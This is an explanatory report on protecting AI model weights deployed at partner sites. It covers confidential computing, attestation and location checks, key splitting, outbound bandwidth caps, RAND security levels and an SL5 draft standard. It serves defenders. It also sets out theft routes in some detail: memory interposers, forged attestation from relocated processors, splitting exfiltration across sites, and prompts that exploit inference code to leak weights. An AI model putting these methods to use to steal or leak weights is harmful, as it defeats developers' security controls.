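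Failed GPUs should be counted as well as locked up. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, a site with 1,000 GPUs expects 50 failures, and the number would usually fall between 36 and 64. An operator that falsely reported 40 working GPUs as failed in one year, to practice opening chip packages, would push the total to about 90, which should stand out. A site with 10,000 GPUs expects 500 failures, give or take about 44, so 40 extra ones could go unnoticed. At a large site, the developer should have its own staff test every GPU that the partner reports as failed, then destroy the faulty ones before they leave the cage. Suppliers may want failed parts back under warranty, so the purchase contract has to allow the parts to be destroyed instead.

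### Known chips in known places

An allow-list names the individual processors that may receive keys. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, suggests such lists as a stricter alternative to checking that a machine is in a secure data center. The list should include GPUs, because a thief can use a genuine GPU's report from another computer. The developer must also update it promptly. With monthly updates, a processor that leaves for repair could remain eligible for keys for weeks.

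Location checks spread after the memory-tapping attacks of 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a Ritual employee, explains why they were needed. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone could boot it on suitable hardware in a basement and get an Intel attestation report that looked exactly like one from a Google data center.

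Google has since introduced a provenance check. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, explains that the certificate accompanying an Intel report contains an identifier for the host machine. A customer can look up the identifier in Google's public registry to see whether the machine belongs to Google. The check would detect a report forged with a key from a secondhand processor, but not one forged with a key from a Google server.

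Intel has designed a version that any hosting company could use, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how it works:

1. The provider records the unique identifier of each machine in its fleet.
2. When staff install a machine, it generates a second identity, which a factory reset can replace.
3. The provider signs a statement that this identity belongs to its inventory.
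4. The hardware puts the identity in every attestation report, and the customer's verifier looks for a matching statement.

The replaceable identity helps after someone steals the machine's key, because a reset makes the old endorsement useless to the thief. When the Ritual employee wrote in 2026, Intel had not yet released the tools for this system, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's CVMs.

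"Proof of Cloud" is Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's general term for cryptographic evidence of this kind. It is also the name of an alliance that Secret Network announced with Phala, Near, Oasis, Nillion and others in response to TEE.fail. The alliance's members check where each other's servers are, including by visiting the buildings. According to zkVerify (2025), several members must sign each entry in the alliance's hardware registry.

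Phala claimed that this would let users detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately. But according to the Ritual employee's later account, only inspection by human witnesses was operating. The planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring were not, and the public couldn't yet search the registry. An inspection shows only where a machine was on the day of the visit, so it can't detect a later move.

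| Location check | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|
| Google's provenance check | Google |
| Certificates for CVMs on Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The provider that owns the machine, and Intel |
| Security-chip (TPM) signature proposed by Rezabek and colleagues | The provider that certifies the chip, and the makers of the TPM and CPU |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | The companies that inspect the machines |

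With most of these checks, the customer therefore has to trust what the provider says about its own buildings. This is reasonable if the concern is an impostor. Secret Network, for example, lets machines on Azure join without individual approval because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, while other machines must be on a list or approved by a vote. These checks don't help against a provider that moves its own machines, because the proofs stay valid until the endorsement expires or someone updates the inventory, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out.

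The TPM scheme also limits how long a machine may take to answer, in order to detect the delay from relaying the question to a distant machine. Signals in optical fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a laboratory 20 kilometers away would add only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. The time limit could expose a machine on another continent, but a delay this short would probably go undetected.

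A developer with access to the site can check for itself that the listed machines are there. An inspector picks a server, reads its serial number, restarts it and confirms that the key server receives a request from that machine's processor at that moment. Unannounced visits make it risky for the operator to keep a listed machine elsewhere. The inspector should also open the server to look for a recorder attached to its memory.

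### Rules for releasing keys

Earlier controls can fail without anyone noticing, so the key server should treat a valid attestation report as only one of several conditions. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and suggest enforcing this by splitting secrets between them. A simple way to split the 32-byte model key K is to choose a random 32-byte number A and compute

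B = K ⊕ A

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One custodian holds A and the other holds B. Neither number alone reveals anything about K, but B ⊕ A gives K back. A thief who recruits one custodian gets nothing useful from that person's share. The protection ends once the two shares come together, so this has to happen somewhere the partner can't reach.

The developer can also agree on restart times with the partner and refuse requests outside them. When a rack with 36 CPUs restarts, the key server should get 36 requests, and a thirty-seventh should trigger an alarm. A careful thief would avoid the alarm by keeping one CPU switched off and sending a forged request in its place, so the developer should also check that all 36 CPUs start their share of the work after they receive their keys.

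These rules make the service less reliable. If a server crashes at night, it may have to stay off until someone has checked the footage and approved a new key. A developer who finds this too disruptive could automatically approve a limited number of single restarts, but a thief willing to wait needs only one.

### Capping the outbound link

If an attacker gets plaintext weights inside the site and tries to send them out over the network, a hardware limit on outbound traffic can make this very slow. Thiergart and colleagues propose such a limit for the isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models, because it works even if nobody detects the theft. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker who controls the network equipment could change one set in software.

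The example model is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so the time to send it is

t = 8,000,000,000,000 bits / outbound rate

At 10 megabits per second, this comes to 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. The table also shows how many people the link could serve at 50 tokens per second each, with 4 bytes of text per token. It ignores compression and encryption overhead.

| Outbound cap | Time to send the example model | People served at once |
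|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | 625 |
| 100 kilobits per second | About 2.5 years | 62 |

The cap works because answers are much smaller than weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this as an assumption and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. A developer can fit more users under the same cap by sending out only final answers and keeping the model's reasoning text inside the protected area.

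Nine days is too short to protect a new model's value, but 93 days is more useful. If, as assumed earlier, weights are worth $250 million for each month until a free model catches up, and that takes four months, a 93-day theft that started on release day would yield about $240 million instead of $1 billion. The thief also has to share the link with paying users. If answers to those users fill 90% of it, the theft takes ten times as long, unless the thief slows the service and risks discovery.

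A thief who accepts a less accurate copy can speed up the transfer by compressing the weights before sending them. If ten sites run the same model, each with a 1-megabit cap, an attacker inside all of them can also take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in about nine days. The developer should account for all its sites when setting the cap.

The 1-megabit-per-second network cap does nothing against someone who records data inside the room, because the recording never crosses the network. A person who spends an hour filling a 1-terabyte drive and carrying it outside has moved data at 2.2 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times the cap. Someone who carries out a processor can extract its attestation key elsewhere. Only searches, custody records and control of parts address these thefts.

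The cap doesn't protect the model key either, because the key is small enough to pass through almost instantly. If the partner keeps the encrypted weights on ordinary storage outside the capped area, a thief with the key can decrypt them there. So the encrypted file has to stay behind the cap too, with no backup elsewhere at the site. The inbound link can be fast, so loading a new model doesn't have to take 93 days.

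### RAND's secure inference data centers

All these controls are meant to secure a site built for general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) concludes that this approach has "limited upside" against a state. The paper starts with a generic data center, removes every step and feature it can do without, and then defines how the remaining parts must behave. The result is a custom facility with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. Its service is intermittent, and users have to tolerate delays.

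RAND's design for secure inference data centers, published in August 2026, takes a similar approach. It aims to protect models at SL5 through strict partitioning, one-way data links and formally verified protocols between the partitions.

Partitioning divides the system so that a break-in to one part doesn't expose the rest. For example, the computers that receive prompts from users could be separate from those that hold the weights. The one-way links are data diodes, network devices whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall is not an adequate substitute because an attacker who exploits a flaw in its software can change its rules.

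If no data can leave a system, its secrets stay inside even after an attacker takes control of it. An inference site can't fully have this guarantee because it must send answers to users. One diode can bring prompts in and another can send answers out, but weights disguised as answers could leave through the outbound diode. The protocol that decides what may cross is therefore critical. Formal verification proves mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. RAND keeps the components small and purpose-built, which makes such proofs more practical. The proof doesn't cover anything missing from the specification, such as a recorder attached to the wiring.

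RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends sites built this way for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its inference software every week or serves millions of people would find them hard to use. RAND says developers can build the sites now with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the complete system still has to be proven in operation.

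### What the TEE still adds

One objection is that the developer wanted a TEE because it didn't fully trust the partner, and now has to trust the partner's site to protect the TEE. A reader of the Ritual employee's post raised this objection, asking whether the argument meant that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The employee replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical control of the machine, and that keeping the machine in the provider's data center addresses that problem. The employee conceded that a government with power over the provider remains a threat.

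The reply is sound where different people control the software and the hardware. The TEE is designed to stop an administrator in another city from copying a server's memory, which a camera can't see. It can't stop a technician in the cage from fitting an interposer, but a second person there might. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach assume a similar division. They trust the provider to keep the machine physically intact and to issue correct certificates, but not with any data that its software could reach.

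A TEE that stops administrators greatly reduces the number of people who could steal the weights alone. Suppose 300 administrators can log in to a partner's hosts, 15 technicians can enter the cage, and a thief has a 0.1% chance per year of recruiting each of them. Without a TEE, any of the 315 could take the weights, and the thief has a 27% chance of recruiting at least one in a year. If the TEE stops the administrators, the chance falls to 1.5%, even if every recruited technician succeeds. An unpublished flaw in the TEE would make the administrators a threat again.

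Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's CVM firmware before moving to Apple in 2025, has criticized the goal of making it unnecessary to trust the host. The Ritual employee quotes Glaze describing the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On this view, the TEE is worth having even though the provider could defeat it.

The objection is much stronger when the partner's management is the attacker. Management directs both the administrators and the technicians, and can sign false location statements. It still has to tamper with hardware to defeat the TEE, but the partner's own guards won't report that. The developer can separate administrative and physical control again by owning the servers, holding the only keys to the cage and having its own employee present whenever anyone opens a machine.

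## Deciding which security level a partner site can support

To choose a site for a model, a developer has to know how much protection the model needs and how much the site can provide. RAND helps only with assessing the site, so each developer has to decide which level each model needs. RAND presents its lists of measures as benchmarks, so a site could reach a level by other means that achieve the same goals.

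### RAND's conditions for a TEE at SL4

RAND's 2024 report calls for confidential computing at SL4 "when available", and sets three conditions:

1. The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
2. The TEE itself generates the key that encrypts the weights, and holds the only copy.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that the developer has specified in advance and had audited. The code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's answers.

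RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs did not protect against physical attacks. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD have since published statements of what their TEEs are meant to protect against, and these still exclude many physical attacks, so no configuration of their current hardware meets all of RAND's conditions.

Keeping the only copy of the key inside the TEE is also awkward because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, some CVMs have nowhere to store a key permanently. A key service inside such a CVM would have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory, so a power cut would destroy the key. The developer would then have to reload the model from its own master copy.

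This condition makes sense only if the TEE resists physical attacks. Until it does, keeping the key on the developer's server is safer than following RAND's text.

The condition on code is the closest to achievable. Attestation shows which program is running, and an audit can show that its source code doesn't leak the weights. Someone still has to check that the running program came from that source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties independently compile the same source code and compare the results. The software around the program is harder to check, because the CVM also contains an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and CUDA, whose code NVIDIA keeps closed. RAND also wants source-code audits for hardware, and names GPUs and network cards as particularly large gaps.

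### Other SL4 requirements at a partner site

Even a TEE that met all three conditions would not bring a site to SL4, because RAND lists dozens of other measures. Several are difficult when someone else runs the building:

- The developer's hardware needs at least a room of its own. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't isolate the weights well enough, but that a more specialized service might.
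- Third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected machines. Read literally, this bars the partner's technicians, so the developer's own staff would have to do the repairs.
- Neither one person nor a pair can reach the machines without further approval. Two-person work on racks is therefore not enough by itself.
- Every outside connection goes through simple, special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.
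- Hardware limits the total output to a small share of the weights' size per year. RAND gives 5% as an example and says that the threshold needs more research.

The output limit would be the most disruptive for a commercial service. For the example model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, so the average rate is

50,000,000,000 bytes × 8 / 31,536,000 seconds = about 12,700 bits per second

At 50 tokens per second and 4 bytes per token, each user needs 1,600 bits per second, so the site could serve about eight people at once. The 1 megabit per second cap considered earlier is almost 80 times looser. RAND also advises developers to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller, since a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy. Doing so would reduce the site's limit to less than one user needs.

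RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. If each of the 18 copies that fit in a Rubin rack counted as a separate setup, the rack could serve about 140 people. But an attacker inside all 18 could take a different 5% from each and have 90% of the model within a year.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to normal use. For a service with thousands of simultaneous users, the calculation supports the second group's view of the damage, at least for a limit of 5% a year. A looser limit could still be worthwhile, but the developer shouldn't describe it as meeting RAND's example.

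### What RAND asks at SL5

At SL5, RAND offers two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave, and only after several people approve each transfer. The other is a hardware security module (HSM) built for AI. The weights would exist only inside this device, which could run the model and fine-tune it within limits, and its circuits would make it impossible to output the weights.

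RAND expected every production deployment at SL5 to use such devices, including deployments on customers' premises. Each would need an enclosure that resists advanced physical attacks. RAND called for "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, because that standard has only four levels. RAND also warned that certification might not be enough and recommended getting advice from national security agencies.

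RAND knew of no such device in 2024. In 2026, the experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among possible improvements to AI security.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's standard, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips. The group wants a developer that has prepared these measures to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

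The table compares the draft's main requirements for accelerators with NVIDIA's current GPUs. The shortfalls are those that Thiergart and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Purpose | NVIDIA's GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust and attestation | A remote party can check the chip before sending data | Present |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone who taps a link gets only ciphertext | Present since Blackwell |
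| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | The host can't override it, even with full privileges | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Signature checks on all code, including each operation of the model | A hostile host can't run its own code on the weights | Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE, and nothing prevents harmful combinations of permitted operations |
| Tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext | Covers the processor cores and memory as well as the key store | The vendor's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks |

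Under the draft, an accelerator must cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and must encrypt the results before restoring that access. NVIDIA's design falls short of these requirements because the CVM handles the weights before the accelerator does.

Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the developer doesn't have to trust the CPU. If the CPU handled only ciphertext, a memory interposer could no longer capture the model key there. But a chipmaker has to include such features before it sends a design to the factory, so a developer that wants them has to negotiate with the maker years ahead and can't add them to the GPUs it already has.

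For buildings, the draft adapts the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, because those signals can reveal what the computers are processing. Racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion.

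Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores sensitive material. The Ritual employee estimates that fitting a memory interposer takes about 15 minutes, so the faster response could interrupt an intruder, but an authorized technician wouldn't set off the alarm.

Staff are assigned one of five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest may enter the protected area without an escort. The organization rescreens these people every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for those at the lowest level. A partner's technicians would all need this vetting or a constant escort.

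The developer's own security chief or site manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. The question matters more at a partner site, because both companies lose business if the building fails certification.

### The ban on external connections

The draft also prohibits any connection between the protected network and outside networks. Facilities in different places can share the network if each one meets the standard and if two encryption devices from different suppliers protect every link between them. The network contains "no publicly accessible system components", so a site that answers prompts from outside customers over the internet can't comply.

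A better TEE wouldn't resolve this conflict. The program inside the TEE still has to read prompts and send answers. An attacker could write a prompt that exploits a flaw in that program and makes it send out pieces of the weights disguised as answers. The memory would stay isolated and attestation would still succeed, because the machine had loaded the approved program. The ban removes the route that both the prompt and the stolen weights would take.

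Thiergart and colleagues also treat prompts from outside as potentially malicious data. Under their rules, all outside data is held in a separate area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags, or at least a sample of it. They concede that current screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers, so the procedure would slow a chat service without reliably protecting it from them.

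The draft is mainly meant for a different case, in which a developer's models are close to automating AI research inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of such a model's value to come from that research than from customers, so banning outside connections would sacrifice less of its value than it would for a model that mainly serves customers.

RAND's 2024 report is more flexible than the draft standard. At SL5 it allows connections for production models through dedicated hardware that adds noise and delays, as long as the weights stay in the HSM-like devices. RAND's later design for secure inference data centers also lets model answers leave the data center under strict controls. A site with outside customers could therefore fail the draft standard and still aim for SL5 as RAND defines it, but it would need hardware that nobody sells yet.

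### What leading developers promise

Developers set their own security commitments in published safety frameworks. Anthropic has used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers don't correspond to RAND's. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

At the time, ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who tried to steal the weights. The requirement therefore didn't cover intelligence services that targeted the company. The policy also excluded sophisticated insiders, although RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. A technician at a partner site whom an intelligence service has recruited would fall under both exclusions.

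According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic released a substantially different version on February 24, 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports, and sets rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix now contains notes on the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The 2025 definition of ASL-3 may no longer apply, so a partner or customer who wants to know how Anthropic currently protects a particular model should start with the latest risk report.

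Gekker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators. This is a goal for the industry and doesn't commit OpenAI to a level of protection.

A promise to use confidential computing is also vague, because a developer could keep it with a GPU TEE whose vendor excludes from its threat model the attacks that matter most at a partner site. For the commitment to be useful here, the developer has to specify which attackers it covers and whether they include the partner's staff and the host country's government.

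These commitments matter because leading models already run in other companies' clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Anthropic's models, and Microsoft serves OpenAI's. Gekker and colleagues describe joint work on confidential inference by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic. Google can serve its own models from its own data centers without an outside partner, but technicians there would still have physical access to the hardware.

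### Three views of the TEE's role

Many specialists consider a TEE a necessary layer of security. Gekker and colleagues argue that guarding the edge of a network can't protect weights in use. They add that a TEE lets a developer run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own and lets companies prove to outsiders that they have kept a security promise, although the TEE.fail attack has since weakened that proof.

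Physical custody alone wouldn't stop a remote administrator, which is a reason to use a TEE as well. A skeptic would call the TEE a distraction from custody, because it depends on the partner's locks and staff anyway and its name may persuade managers that they can spend less on both. The draft standard partly supports this view, since it describes physical security as "the foundation for all other SL5 protections", but it also requires stronger TEE features in accelerators.

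Better hardware would help a developer reach SL4, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. An accelerator that took encrypted weights directly and erased them when someone opened it would help especially. Some see the TEE as a route to SL4 once the hardware improves, and RAND's phrase "when available" and its proposal for HSM-like devices reflect this hope. Even with a new chip, the developer would still need the separate room, the limit on output and the ban on third-party access.

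The evidence favors treating the TEE as a necessary layer of security. But, as the skeptics argue, a developer should give a site credit for the TEE only against attackers who can't touch the machines, unless other controls keep those who can from using that access.

### Three deployments

The judgments below assume Blackwell GPUs with current Intel or AMD CPUs. The developer keeps the model key on its own server in its home country and sends it only to listed processors. The cloud region is in the developer's home country, and all three sites have the controls on racks, parts and key release described earlier, except where noted in the table.

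| Deployment | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company's region | Yes, on dedicated machines and a dedicated network, with nobody working on a rack alone | No. The TEE excludes physical attacks, the partner's staff maintain the machines, and a busy service exceeds RAND's output limit | No. The site serves outside customers, and the accelerators have no tamper response |
| Developer's machines in a leased foreign hall | Yes, if the developer's staff control the cage and do the repairs | No. The hardware has the same gaps, and the host state can send in its own specialists | No. The reasons for SL4 apply, and a top-priority operation could use the state's full powers |
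| Customer's own premises | Only if the developer's staff control the machines | No. The customer controls the building and has unlimited time | No. The site might manage without outside connections, but it lacks the hardware and the independently vetted staff |

Even the cloud region's SL3 rating has conditions that an ordinary cloud contract may not meet. RAND wants machines that the developer shares with no other organization, and a network reserved for sensitive data. Its example is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's service for US government work, rather than standard AWS. Everyone who enters must pass at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints, and staff must search the premises for unauthorized devices about once a month. The search should include the inside of the servers, where a technician would hide an interposer.

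RAND's rule on independent layers explains why the region stops at SL3. The rule requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it would hold even after all the others failed.

Suppose a technician and an administrator together attack an Intel server with a memory interposer. If the rack controls fail, the TEE fails too, so the rack controls and the TEE count as one layer against these attackers. The key-release rules are a second layer because the developer's server can refuse a request that comes at the wrong time, but they are weak against a thief who waits for a real restart. An outbound cap adds little against thieves inside the building, so the developer can claim two layers.

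**The leased hall** is better protected than the cloud region against the partner's own staff, because they have no reason to touch the machines. But the rating doesn't measure the risk from the host state, because RAND mostly assumed a foreign thief when defining its levels. The developer should record this risk separately. If it wouldn't accept the host state having the model, it should not put the weights there, even though the hall supports SL3.

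Customers' premises vary more than the other two kinds of site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list them among the places where a TEE lets a developer deploy a model without sharing it, which holds if the customer attacks only through software. But a customer usually employs both the technicians and the administrators, so a dishonest manager could bring together the one of each that TEE.fail requires without recruiting outsiders.

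A defense ministry could be an exception. It may have better guards and more carefully vetted staff than any cloud company, and if all its users work inside the protected buildings, it doesn't need an outside connection for prompts. It would still need a way to receive keys and updates. If the developer is willing to let the ministry have the weights, the remaining threat comes from outsiders and disloyal staff, and the site could reach a higher security level than an ordinary customer's.

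A model is only as well protected as the least secure site that holds its weights, so the developer should set the required security level for each model before choosing sites and refuse any site below that level.

For a model that needs SL4, that currently means refusing all three deployments. The developer can instead keep the model in its own facilities and let the partner's users reach it over the network, so that no weights are stored at the partner site. Those facilities then have to meet SL4 using the same commercial GPUs, but no partner staff work there. If a customer can't send its data elsewhere, the developer can offer a less capable model that needs only SL3.
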